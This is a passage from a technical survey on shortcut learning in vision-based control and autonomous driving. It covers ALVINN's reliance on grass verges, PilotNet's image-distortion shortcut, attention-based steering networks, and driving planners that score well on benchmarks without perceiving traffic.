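VIGOR uses the first protocol, in which the agent trains with the plain background. Dropping reconstruction does not solve the problem in this protocol. TD-MPC2, the world model on which VIGOR builds, has no decoder, yet it had the lowest average of the nine methods that Park and colleagues tested. Its normalised score was only about 0.05 on the hard level of video backgrounds. The main cause is that training never determined how the network should respond to anything other than the plain background. The decoder matters less because a plain background takes up little room in a code.

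Planning can make the damage worse. TD-MPC2 chooses an action by predicting several codes in a row, each from the one before. If an unfamiliar background shifts the first code by 0.1 and each prediction increases the error by half, the error is 0.34 after three steps. Errors compound the same way in a closed loop, but here they build up in the agent's predictions before the body moves.

The earlier *Dream to Generalize* addressed this with Dr. G, a method that replaces Dreamer's reconstruction with contrastive learning. Training makes the codes of two altered copies of an image match each other better than they match the codes of other images. If the match value is 3 for the right copy and 1 and 0 for two others, a softmax gives the right copy a share of 0.84, which training increases. Random photographs cover the background, so the body is the most reliable clue to which copies belong together.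 A second contrastive task applies the same idea to predicted codes. Ha and colleagues reported that Dr. G scored 782 points for walking on video hard, compared with 1 for the original Dreamer.

Park and colleagues' results are much less favourable to Dr. G. Averaged over their seven kinds of change, which include lighting and camera position, it scored 624, slightly below DreamerV3 at 635. This doesn't contradict Ha and colleagues' results, because the tests differ and DreamerV3 is newer than their baseline. But it suggests that much of Dr. G's original lead came from a weak baseline or from the focus on video.

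VIGOR applies only small shifts to half of each training batch and overlays photographs on the other half. The model has to predict, from the overlaid images, the future codes that the shifted images produce. A second loss pulls together the codes of the two versions of each image to keep the encoder from drifting.

On two of the tasks, the complete method averaged 823 points. Applying the photographs to every image lowered the average to 516, below the 690 reached with no photographs. Training evidently requires some lightly altered images as a stable reference. The average was 734 without the loss on predicted codes and 770 without the loss on the encoder. The same approach raised DreamerV3's average over all six tasks and seven kinds of change from 635 to 768, so it works with more than one type of world model.

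VIGOR has a modest overall lead, with 778 points against 752 for SRM, which alters the spatial frequencies of its training images and uses no world model. Camera rotations remain difficult for VIGOR, and it was not the best method with video backgrounds. SimGRL had the highest normalised score on the hard level, about 0.79. It also uses no world model, and it lays photographs over every training image.

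## Steering networks and the roadside, from ALVINN onward

Altering training images made the simulated walkers less dependent on their background, but it can also create a new shortcut, as it did in ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) describes two shortcuts that ALVINN learned, one from the software that altered its training images and the other from the grass beside a highway.

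### ALVINN and the smeared lane line

ALVINN receives a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels. All 960 pixels connect to four or five hidden units, which connect to 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. With five hidden units, the network has 4,950 connections, making it about as small as AttentionAgent.

ALVINN learns by imitating a person who drives the van for about four minutes. Because the person stays near the middle of the road, the camera records no examples of recovering from a mistake. Pomerleau created these examples in software. From each camera image, his program made 14 more, shifted by up to 0.6 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back. DAgger later obtained such examples from the expert instead.

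A network trained without these extra images drove off the right side of a 100-metre stretch of cycle path. A network trained with them drove the van along the whole stretch, on average 28.9 cm right of centre. Keeping a store of 200 training images, so that recent ones did not dominate, reduced the average offset to 2.7 cm.

Shifting an image exposes a strip of ground that the camera did not record, which the program has to fill in. A simple fill-in smeared the lane line at the edge of the picture. Larger shifts produced longer smears and required sharper steering corrections, so the network learned to choose the steering angle from the smear's length. Real camera images contain no smears, and the network drove poorly on them. A more realistic fill-in cut the steering error from 3.5 to 2.2 units.

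### Grass, guardrails and a bridge

According to a popular story, ALVINN steered by the grass verge and failed when it came to a bridge. Pomerleau's thesis confirms this for one network, which he trained on about two miles of a four-lane divided highway.

In the training images, the grass on the left side of the road formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle grew as the van moved left, so its size indicated how far to steer right. The network gave large weights to pixels in the upper corners and little weight to the centre and bottom of the image. Pomerleau then tested the network on 180 new images, 32 of which showed a guardrail on the left. On those 32, the average steering error was more than double the average for the whole set.

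The network drove for about four miles on a stretch of highway with little traffic and no guardrails. It swerved slightly towards or away from passing cars, depending on how bright they were against the background. At a bridge, where concrete barriers replaced the grass, the van swerved sharply and the safety driver had to intervene.

An earlier network had a similar problem with a ditch. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained it on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from side to side. The network had learned only weak detectors for the road itself, which were just enough to keep the van on it.

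Grass and ditches are useful cues because their edges run parallel to the road. Pinto's racing agent used a grass area to steer for the same reason. These cues fail only where the roadside changes, which may be rare in the training data.

Pomerleau argues that a longer training drive would not necessarily fix this, even if it included a bridge. In the one-dimensional Sonic example, one extra level removed the dependence on the background, but there the shared part of the observation gave the correct action exactly. If a network detects the lane markings imperfectly, using the grass can still improve its average accuracy. Suppose using the grass lowers the squared error by 0.1 on each of 99 images and raises it by 5 on one image of a bridge. The total error still falls by 4.9, so training leads the network to use the grass.

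### Noise shaped like roadside objects

Adding independent random noise to every pixel is a common way to stop a network from relying on accidental details. Pomerleau trained networks with several strengths of Gaussian noise, and all of them steered worse than the one trained without noise, particularly on the guardrail images.

The noise made the network more dependent on the grass because it obscured small features more than large ones. With a standard deviation of 0.8 per pixel, the average brightness of a 25-pixel lane marking is uncertain by 0.16, while that of a 225-pixel patch of grass is uncertain by only 0.05. In the three-term controller, varying the background removed the dependence because the road signal stayed accurate. Gaussian noise damages both signals, and here it damaged the road signal, which was the better one, more than the grass signal.

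Pomerleau therefore designed "structured noise", which imitates objects that appear, disappear or change colour. The program alters three of every four training presentations, as follows:

1. It picks a random pixel, favouring the upper corners, where roadside objects usually appear.
2. If the pixel belongs to a uniform region about the size of a real object, the program gives the whole region a new brightness. The patch of grass might turn from dark to light, for example.
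3. Otherwise, it usually draws a new object there and fills it with a random uniform brightness.

To give a new object a plausible shape, the program uses the network's own weights. It picks a hidden unit at random and compares the weights that connect each pixel to that unit. If s is the starting pixel, another pixel i joins the object when

a·|wᵢ − wₛ| + (1 − a)·distance(i, s)

is below a threshold. The first term makes the object follow areas of similar weight, and the second keeps it compact. Pomerleau drew a at random between 0.1 and 0.3. Pixels with similar weights all push the hidden unit in the same direction, so an object of this shape disturbs the network strongly for its size. The training thus concentrates on the kinds of objects that would mislead the network most.

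After this training, the network relied mainly on the line marking the left edge of the lane. Its error on the guardrail images was about the same as on the whole test set. On the same highway, its best run covered 21.2 miles, including the bridge where the earlier network had failed, and ended where the road's width changed significantly. The two distances come from single runs, so their ratio is only a rough measure of the improvement.

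The method depends on knowing in advance which parts of the image are unreliable. Pomerleau acknowledges that the bias towards the corners is a simplification, because in traffic a car directly ahead can hide the centre of the road.

### PilotNet and the shift test

PilotNet, a steering system that NVIDIA began developing in 2015, follows the same approach with a much larger convolutional network. It learns from recorded human driving and from added images that show the road as it looks when the car is out of position. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) examined which parts of the image determine its steering.

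The saliency map was made by averaging the outputs of all the filters in each convolutional layer into one map, then combining these maps. The map from the last layer was enlarged and multiplied by the map from the layer before, and this was repeated down to the input image. A region is bright in the final map only if it produces strong responses in every layer. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower parts of other cars, grass at the edge of the road, and bushes beside it.

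To check whether these regions controlled the steering, the researchers divided each of 200 images into two parts. The first contained the highlighted pixels and a 30-pixel margin around them, and the second contained everything else. They moved one part sideways while keeping the other fixed, then measured the median change in steering.

Moving the highlighted part of the image changed the steering in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving the rest had a much smaller effect. The highlighted regions therefore mattered to the steering, and this test is stronger evidence of that than a plausible-looking map.

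The margin makes the result less precise than it sounds. Early versions of PilotNet took images of 209 by 65 pixels as input, according to NVIDIA's later description. If the researchers added the margin at that resolution, a single highlighted pixel in the middle could grow into a region almost as tall as the image. They do not report how much of each image the highlighted part covered.

The test also can't separate the road's effect on steering from the roadside's, because it moves highlighted grass and bushes together with the lane markings. ALVINN would probably have passed a similar test, since moving the grass would have changed its steering. Researchers would have to replace the grass while leaving the road in place to find out whether PilotNet depends on the grass.

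*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar but unplanned case in Las Vegas. The team had trained PilotNet on a closed course for a public demonstration at the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show. A change from rain to sun had already made the driving worse. Then, shortly before the opening, the fences and banners around the course changed, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. Retraining on recordings with different lighting and different objects around the track fixed both problems, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of the fences and banners.

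### A network that followed image distortions

PilotNet later learned a shortcut much like ALVINN's smear. To show the car out of position, NVIDIA's software transforms each picture as if the world were flat. This works for the road surface but distorts anything above it, such as a utility pole, and the distortion indicates how far the software has moved the viewpoint.

The team's main simulator used the same transformation. It replayed recorded drives but let PilotNet steer, transforming each frame to match the simulated car's position. In mid-2019, PilotNet's results in the simulator kept improving while its driving on real roads became less stable. One clue was that networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator whenever the human driver in the recording had done so. The networks were following the path with the least distortion, which was the path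 of the original car.

The smear in ALVINN's training images was absent on the road, so tests on real images exposed the network's reliance on it. PilotNet's simulator was closed-loop, but its images contained the same distortions as the training images, so a network that relied on those distortions scored well.

To measure the problem, the team recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that uses only the road should take the same path in the simulations based on each recording. The score is 0% if the recording does not affect the network's position and 100% if the network fully copies the driver's offset. For example, if the driver was 0.4 metres left of centre in one recording and 0.4 metres right in the other, and the network drove 0.1 metres to the same side each time, the score would be 25%.

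Networks trained to reproduce the human driver's path often scored above 50%. When the team instead trained them to follow the lane centre marked by people, the score fell below 5% and the cars drove very well on real roads. Bojarski and colleagues attribute the difference to the drivers' natural deviations from the centre, typically about 20 cm, which made the distortions less consistent.

The new target also changes which cue is more accurate. Suppose the driver was 0.2 metres left of the centre and the software moves the view another 0.5 metres left, so the lane lines show an offset of 0.7 metres. Returning to the driver's path requires a correction of 0.5 metres, which the distortion indicates exactly, while returning to the centre requires 0.7 metres, as the lane lines show. The distortion was the better predictor of the first target, so more data of the same kind would not have removed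 this shortcut.

### Masking attention one region at a time

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built attention into a steering network and then checked which attended regions affected its output. They used about 16 hours of recorded driving, mostly on highways in clear daytime weather.

Kim and Canny's network first turns an 80 by 160 pixel image into a 10 by 20 grid of cells, each described by 64 numbers. An LSTM gives every cell an attention weight, and the 200 weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each cell's numbers by its weight and uses the results to predict how sharply to turn. Earlier attention models added the weighted cells together, but they kept the cells separate, which preserves their locations and made the predictions considerably more accurate.

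The attention map often contains several separate bright areas, or "blobs". Kim and Canny checked these in four steps:

1. They scattered 500 points over the map at random, with more points where attention was higher.
2. A clustering algorithm grouped points that lay close together and discarded isolated ones.
3. They drew an outline around each group and set all the image pixels inside it to zero.
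4. They ran the network again and measured how much worse its steering prediction became.

A blob was removed from the map as spurious if masking it had no effect. Some blobs are spurious because the network must attend to a place before it can identify what is there. For instance, it may attend to trees and bushes where road signs often stand, then make no use of them.

Kim and Canny call a region spurious if it received attention but did not influence the steering. A spurious correlation, by contrast, does influence the action. If their method had been applied to ALVINN, it would have kept the grass on the attention map because the grass influenced the steering. The method can correct a misleading map of the regions a network uses, but it does not show whether the network should be using them.

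Masking one region at a time can also miss cues that duplicate each other. If a network uses whichever of two lane lines is clearer, and both are equally clear, masking either one leaves the steering unchanged. The method would then remove both lines from the map, even though the steering depends on having at least one of them. Black patches also look unlike the network's training images, which is a general problem with maps made by covering parts of an image.

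### Training attention towards relevant objects

One remedy for a network that attends to the wrong regions is to train its attention directly. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) does this with CIL++, a network that learns to drive by imitation from three cameras. Training combines the usual penalty for differing from the expert's action with an "attention loss", which penalizes the network when its attention differs from a mask of relevant things nearby, such as the lanes. The attention loss has ten times the weight of the action penalty. The trained network doesn't need the masks, so it runs as fast as before.

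The researchers compared this with two simpler uses of the same masks. One adds the mask to the camera image as a fourth channel beside the three colours, and the other multiplies the image by the mask, which suppresses everything outside it. Both need masks during driving as well as training. The researchers trained all the networks on 14 hours of driving in one simulated town and tested them in another with new weather. The figures are percentages of routes completed.

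| Method | Exact masks | Noisy masks |
|---|---|---|
| CIL++ without masks | 41 | – |
| Mask as an extra channel | 42 | 35 |
| Image multiplied by the mask | 66 | 66 |
| Attention loss | 79 | 71 |

The extra channel showed where the relevant objects were but did not make the network use this information, and the results hardly changed. The attention loss nearly doubled the success rate. Its lead over multiplying the image is less certain, because the results varied by about 9 to 13 points over three test runs. Those runs repeated the driving with different traffic, so they do not measure how much retraining the networks would change the results.

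The attention loss helped most when data were scarce. With four hours of driving, it raised the success rate, which measures how often the network reached its destination, from 16% to 65%. In a separate test, networks trained with the loss on two kinds of weather did about as well as networks trained without it on four. With 55 hours of more varied driving, the success rate rose only from 70% to 73%, which could be due to chance. But the network drove more safely, raising its driving score, which also penalizes collisions and traffic violations, from 36 to 58.

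These tests changed the town and the weather together, so they don't isolate the effect of the roadside. They also don't show that the network ignored everything outside the masks. In Gerigk and colleagues' robot experiments, a policy could still follow a misleading image when its attention to that image was low.

### Recent tests with noise and rain

Researchers still use small steering networks to study robustness. *Depth Matters* (2025) tested networks that combine colour images with depth, choosing those that had already completed five laps of a track without crashing. When the researchers added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1, then 0.2 and 0.3, one of the networks still drove without crashing, and its attention maps stayed fairly stable.

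AttentionAgent, by contrast, failed completely when noise replaced the grass. The two tests differ because added noise leaves the original scene underneath, and a convolutional network can average much of the noise away. Pomerleau's results also suggest that a network that tolerates Gaussian noise may still depend on the roadside, because such noise was a poor imitation of the guardrails and passing cars that misled ALVINN.

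*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) covers a wider range of image changes, including blur and weather, at five strengths. It tests DAVE-2, the original PilotNet design, in simulators. While the network drives on altered images, an expert program records the correct action. This produces new training examples much as DAgger does, but with altered images.

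Another approach is to repair the image before it reaches the network, as Gamrian and Goldberg did for Breakout. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) trained a model to remove rain from simulated camera images and gave the results to an unchanged PilotNet, which then steered close to the way it did in clear weather. The test compared steering angles on a highway with only gentle bends and did not measure whether the car stayed in its lane.

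Weather, season, time of day and scenery often change together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) therefore varies these factors separately and in combination, and compares driving policies built on different kinds of network.

Most current end-to-end systems no longer output a single steering angle. By 2020, PilotNet produced a path of 100 points, one metre apart, and a separate controller steered the car along it. PilotNet's average distance between human interventions on highways had risen from about 10 km in early versions to about 500 km. Newer planners such as UniAD and DiffusionDrive also output paths, and their accuracy still drops under severe image noise. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapted six such systems while they were running and recovered an average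 of 36.4% of their lost path accuracy.

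## Driving planners that score well without seeing the traffic

Researchers usually compare driving planners on benchmarks, which score them on recorded or simulated drives. On some benchmarks, a planner can score well with no information about the cars and pedestrians around it. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera images with stored information from earlier drives along the same street. This version scored 91.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 93.7 for the original planner with cameras.

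### The ego-status shortcut

Most planners also receive the car's own speed, acceleration and navigation command as numbers, together called the ego status. These numbers often predict the next few seconds of driving. With speed v and constant acceleration a, a car covers vt + ½at² in t seconds. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 40 metres in four seconds at constant speed, but only 24 metres if it is braking at 2 m/s². A planner that receives this deceleration can predict the shorter path without any information about the red light that made the human driver brake.

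Speed is relevant to driving, so ego status is not background. But it becomes a shortcut in recorded drives because the driver has already begun the correct manoeuvre. When the planner drives by itself, its acceleration comes from its own earlier decisions, which may have been wrong.

Löwens and colleagues trace the problem to nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives on which researchers measured how far a planned path deviated from the human driver's. In 2023, a simple network called AD-MLP achieved competitive scores on nuScenes using only the ego status and the car's past path. A later network, Ego-MLP, did so without the past path. Many nuScenes drives are straightforward, which makes the car's path easier to predict.

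NAVSIM tries to close this gap by filtering out scenes that a car could handle at constant velocity and by scoring plans in a four-second simulation instead of comparing them with the human path. The score combines progress, comfort and time to a possible collision, multiplied by penalties for causing a collision or leaving the drivable area. A small network given only the ego status scores 66.4, while the best camera planners score above 93. The ego status alone is therefore no longer enough to match the best planners, but it can still be a shortcut when combined with other information.

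### MemoryDrivoR

DrivoR, the planner in the memory experiment, turns its camera images into 64 tokens, which are lists of numbers that summarise the scene. One part of the network starts from the ego status and uses attention over the tokens to propose 64 paths. Another part scores the paths, and the highest-scoring path becomes the plan.

MemoryDrivoR, the modified version, never receives an image of the current scene. Löwens and colleagues ran DrivoR's image network on the training drives and stored each frame's tokens with the car's position and heading. In a test, the program retrieves up to ten stored frames from within 20 metres of the car's current position, with at most one from each earlier drive. It labels each frame with its position relative to the car, for example 6 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left. A small network then compresses each frame's 64 tokens to 8, and the planner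 receives these instead of tokens from current camera images.

Most of the stored frames come from several weeks before or after the test drive, so they contain no information about the current traffic. They do show the road layout and some typical conditions, such as how crowded the place tends to be. Compression also removes some of the frames' information about past traffic. When the researchers trained decoders to reconstruct the surroundings from the tokens, average precision for map features barely changed after compression (49.7 to 49.1), but for road users it fell from 10.9 to 7.9.

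The next table compares the camera planner with two versions that receive no current images. The benchmarks use different scoring rules, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Cameras | Ego status only | Ego status and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| RealEngine, safety test | 53.8 | 39.2 | 28.1 |

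On both versions of NAVSIM, memory recovers about nine-tenths of the points the planner loses without cameras. On Bench2Drive, which uses the driving simulator CARLA, it recovers less than half. In RealEngine's safety test, which inserts artificial road users into real scenes, memory makes the planner worse. This may be because a planner that has the road layout drives farther and so has more chances to hit an inserted car. But the test has only 21 scenarios, so the difference between 39.2 and 28.1 is uncertain.

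### Why memory is enough on NAVSIM

NAVSIM gives the planner the recorded ego status and requires a single four-second plan. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes in which MemoryDrivoR stopped at a crosswalk or a red light. In most of them, the ego status already showed the car braking. The stored frames supplied the location of the crosswalk, and the planner only had to continue braking.

Bench2Drive's routes begin with the car standing still, so the initial ego status provides no useful information. RealEngine also has a closed-loop test without inserted road users, in which the recorded status is available only for the first plan. On that test, the camera planner scored 88.2 and MemoryDrivoR scored 72.3, although their open-loop scores on RealEngine were almost the same (86.6 and 87.1, respectively).

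Cautious driving also helps on NAVSIM. MemoryDrivoR tends to drive slowly where traffic is usually dense, and a slow car meets few other road users in four seconds. On NAVSIMv1, it scored 98.3 for avoiding collisions, compared with 99.0 for the camera planner. The largest drop was in progress, from 90.0 to 86.0, which the scoring rule does not penalise heavily.

Caution is less effective on longer drives with more interaction. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes (9.5%) without an infraction, compared with 30.5% for the camera planner. The 21 include all five routes on which a car joins a highway from a ramp, because slowing down before every such junction is enough to pass them. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, MemoryDrivoR's driving score was 28.2, compared with 64.5 for the camera planner. No type of scene in NAVSIMv1 has such a large gap, and in its scenes with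 merging vehicles MemoryDrivoR scored slightly higher than the camera planner (92.2 against 91.5).

A longer test is not enough if little happens in it. HUGSIM-nuScenes lets a planner drive in a closed loop for up to 56 seconds, but its 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes. The camera planner scored 36.4 on this test, and MemoryDrivoR scored 32.2.

### Road layout and memorised places

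The course of the road determines which action is right, so a planner should use it. MemoryDrivoR's high score is therefore unlike the background dependence of the racing agent that followed noise. Replacing the stored frames with a detailed digital map also gave high scores, 86.6 on NAVSIMv1 and 40.8 on NAVSIMv2. Most of the improvement can therefore come from ordinary map information, though the stored frames evidently add something.

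MemoryDrivoR is also a different policy from DrivoR, because the researchers trained it further to use the stored tokens. Its score therefore does not show how DrivoR uses its cameras. DrivoR could react correctly to every pedestrian and still lead by only 2.6 points, because NAVSIM seldom rewards such reactions. This makes the result stronger evidence against the benchmark than against the camera planner.

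Camera planners might also score well by memorising places, since the training and test drives cover many of the same streets. To check this, Löwens and colleagues trained the camera-based DrivoR without any drives from Pittsburgh, about a fifth of the training data, and tested it on Pittsburgh scenes. It scored 42.7 on NAVSIMv2 there, compared with 39.0 for the version trained on all cities. On Bench2Drive, leaving the two simulated test towns out of training changed the driving score from 61.0 to 61.2. If the planner had relied on memorised locations, both scores should have fallen.

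### Pedestrians erased from real images

Changing the traffic in a camera planner's images is a more direct test of whether it reacts to traffic. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from recorded frames and compared the plans of six released planners before and after. They also re-lit the same frames to look like night, which should not bring a plan closer to a pedestrian.

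To erase a pedestrian, their program traced the person's outline and filled the gap with an artificial continuation of the scene. For the one planner with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, it also deleted the laser points on the pedestrian. The re-lighting raised each brightness value to the power 2.2 and multiplied it by 0.45, which reduced a medium brightness of 0.5 to about 0.1. It also weakened the colours and added a blue tint and noise. The edits mostly did what the researchers intended, since a separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of the images after erasure and in 89.9% after re-lighting.

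The main test used 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recorded car was standing still in most of them, so the correct plan was usually the same with or without the pedestrian. To make harder cases, Yang and colleagues also gave the planners false speeds of 4 and 8 m/s. Running six planners on every scene at the recorded speed and both false speeds gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of these, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded path, so the planner needed to react once the pedestrian was visible.

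A reaction counted as genuine avoidance if, on average, the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least 0.5 metres and increased the clearance by at least 0.5 metres. At the recorded speed, the plan also had to move more than it did under re-lighting. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) qualified. For every planner, the median change in clearance was at most 3 centimetres.

The planners also did not react more strongly when the danger was greater. Yang and colleagues measured danger by the deceleration needed to stop two metres short of the pedestrian, v²/(2(d − 2)), where v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the pedestrian in metres. At 8 m/s and 10 metres this is 64/16 = 4 m/s², which is hard braking but possible. The rank correlation between this value and the gain in clearance ranged from −0.37 to 0.07.

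The 1.9% is not an estimate of how often these planners would avoid a real pedestrian. The false speed of 8 m/s conflicts with images from a standing car, especially for planners that receive several frames in a row. The rate was the same at the recorded speeds, but that was one avoidance in 53 cases. The test was also open-loop and compared plans over 2.5 seconds. On a real drive, a planner would replan as it approached the pedestrian and might brake later.

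In a related test on nuScenes frames, collisions depended mainly on the distance each planner planned to cover. DiffusionDrive planned about half the distance that the human driver covered, and at 8 m/s its plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases. SimLingo, trained only in simulation, planned more than twice the human distance and collided in 40.5%. With the pedestrian erased from the images, the rates were 9.2% and 36.6%. DiffusionDrive's low rate is therefore mostly due to its short plans, much as slow driving protected MemoryDrivoR.

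### The effect of re-lighting

Re-lighting changed the plans of all six planners more than erasing the pedestrian did. On the nuScenes frames, erasure changed the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as much. The difference is partly due to the strength of the edits, because re-lighting alters the whole image and erasure only a small part of it. A weaker night effect would presumably have changed the plans less.

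In the dark images, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster, SimLingo 16% faster and LTF, another camera planner, 12% faster. Their plans also passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. A human driver might reasonably slow down at night, but nothing in the scene justified speeding up. DiffusionDriveV2, the planner with LiDAR, slowed by 8% and kept more distance. This may be partly because laser measurements do not depend on the lighting, but the two versions of DiffusionDrive also differ in their training.

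Standard scores did not reflect these differences. Erasing the pedestrian changed the average deviation from the human path on nuScenes by at most 7 centimetres, so this measure can't show whether a planner reacts to pedestrians. Under NAVSIM's scoring rule, AutoVLA, a planner built on a vision-language model, ranked first of the six planners over 783 Singapore scenes but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby.

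### PlanT 2.0 and the construction cones

Editing photographs is laborious and leaves traces. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) avoided this in *PlanT 2.0* by studying a planner that receives no images. PlanT 2.0 drives in CARLA using a simple map of the road and a list of nearby objects with their type, position, size and speed. The researchers can therefore move or delete an object exactly.

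In CARLA's standard scenarios, a construction site consists of a warning sign followed by traffic cones, and the car has to change lanes to pass it. PlanT 2.0 learned to swerve whenever such a site appeared. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane or to the right side of the car's own lane, the planner still swerved as if the site blocked the way. When they removed the cones and left the warning sign in the car's path, the planner planned to drive straight into the sign.

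This mistake comes from the lack of variety in the training scenarios, not from scenery, which the planner never receives. Every construction site in training blocked the lane and had cones, so the cones predicted a lane change as reliably as the blocked lane did. The background in front of the bookshelf robot was a similar cue, except that the planner is supposed to consider the cones.

PlanT 2.0 also learned a shortcut from the car's own rotation. The rule-based expert it imitated started to pull out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was free, so in the training data the road was always clear when the car was turned. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car in four scenarios with oncoming traffic. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming lane was still occupied. Adding slightly shifted and rotated examples to the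 training data had reduced this effect but not removed it.

The inputs did not include the car's own speed. Adding it in preliminary experiments lowered performance, which the researchers attribute to causal confusion, or reliance on spurious correlations. This is another form of the ego-status problem.

Unlike DrivoR, PlanT 2.0 did much worse when its training data left out the test town. On CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres, its normalised driving score fell from 28.6 to 13.4. The town made up almost 40% of the training data, so the drop may come from losing varied examples as well as familiarity with the town.

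### Unfamiliar obstacles in Fail2Drive

In *Fail2Drive*, the same three researchers (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) then tested whether planners with cameras make similar mistakes when they control the car. They built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a familiar scenario and the other an altered version of it. On the altered routes, the success rates of the seven learned planners fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. The table shows success rates in percent for the four strongest planners and for a rule-based driver that receives the simulator's exact data.

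| Planner | Familiar routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0 | 95.3 |

The rule-based driver's result shows that nearly all the altered routes are solvable, but they may still be harder for a planner that has to interpret images. The rule-based driver doesn't need to recognise anything, and the researchers extended its rules to cover the new scenarios.

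The planners coped best with irrelevant objects, such as a crowd on the pavement or a construction site in another lane. Most drove on normally, but SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 slowed by about 10% on average, and PlanT 2.0 made a wide detour around a mailbox that stood on the centre line but did not block its path. Reliance on the scenery was therefore not the main weakness in this benchmark.

Planners did worse when unfamiliar objects required a reaction. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score and the success rate into one number, which is zero if a planner never succeeds. For the four strongest planners, this combined score fell by an average of 7.2% when they had to slow down for something with a new appearance, 33.6% when they had to steer around a new obstacle, and 53.6% when they had to behave in an unfamiliar way, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

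In one of these scenarios, a large wall stood across the road. Four of the five versions of the wall showed a photograph of a road, and several planners treated it as a continuation of the real road. All four planners' scores fell from about 100 to 0. The fifth version had no photograph of a road, so the illusion can't account for every collision. TransFuser++ also failed to stop, even though it has LiDAR, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

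The construction site caused failures here too, and different planners had learned different parts of its fixed arrangement. Removing the cones reduced PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0, which confirms the earlier result in a closed loop. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign instead, and removing it reduced the planner's score from 33 to 0. SimLingo lost about a quarter of its score in the same test.

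### Images and text in vision-language planners

SimLingo can also describe its driving in words. When pedestrians walked along its lane in Fail2Drive, it collided with them in 87% of cases and often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. Planners of this kind build on vision-language models. Much of their input is text, including the car's speed and past positions, so they can learn the ego-status shortcut from that text.

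In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such a model on about 50,000 recorded driving situations. The model received camera images and a text describing the car's state, past movement and route, and it wrote out its reasoning before giving a path. The researchers also trained versions without some of this information, and tested the full version with an image from a contradictory scene. In the closed-loop test, other road users followed their recorded paths regardless of what the car did.

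| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same planner with a contradictory image | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| Text only, no images or reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, no text about the car | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The version without images, like MemoryDrivoR, is a separately trained policy, and its score shows that the benchmark did not require images. The test with the contradictory image is stronger evidence about the planner itself, because the weights stayed the same and the plans hardly got worse. The last row is harder to interpret. A still picture reveals little about the car's speed, so removing the text takes away information that a good planner needs.

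Small errors in the text had large effects. The researchers added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed. At 10 m/s, that drift would move the car 3 metres sideways in three seconds. On average, the planned endpoint shifted about 2.2 times as far as the drift alone would have moved the car, although the images showed no drift. In another test, they mirrored the car's past path from left to right. The written reasoning still correctly indicated a left turn, for example, while the planned path went right. A manual check found such contradictions in every sample inspected.

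Song, Huai and colleagues also found that 11.5% of the final layer's attention went to the image while the model wrote its reasoning, but only 1.8% while it produced the path. The 1.8% share is consistent with the effect of swapping the image.

This planner ignored its written reasoning as well as its images. Replacing the decision in the reasoning with one from a different situation left the open-loop score at 92.4. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, saw a similar result in Alpamayo-1.5, a larger driving model from NVIDIA. Its path did not change when they replaced its reasoning, but they tested this on only one scene. Across the 13 models they compared, accuracy on questions about causes in traffic was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the planned paths (−0.1).

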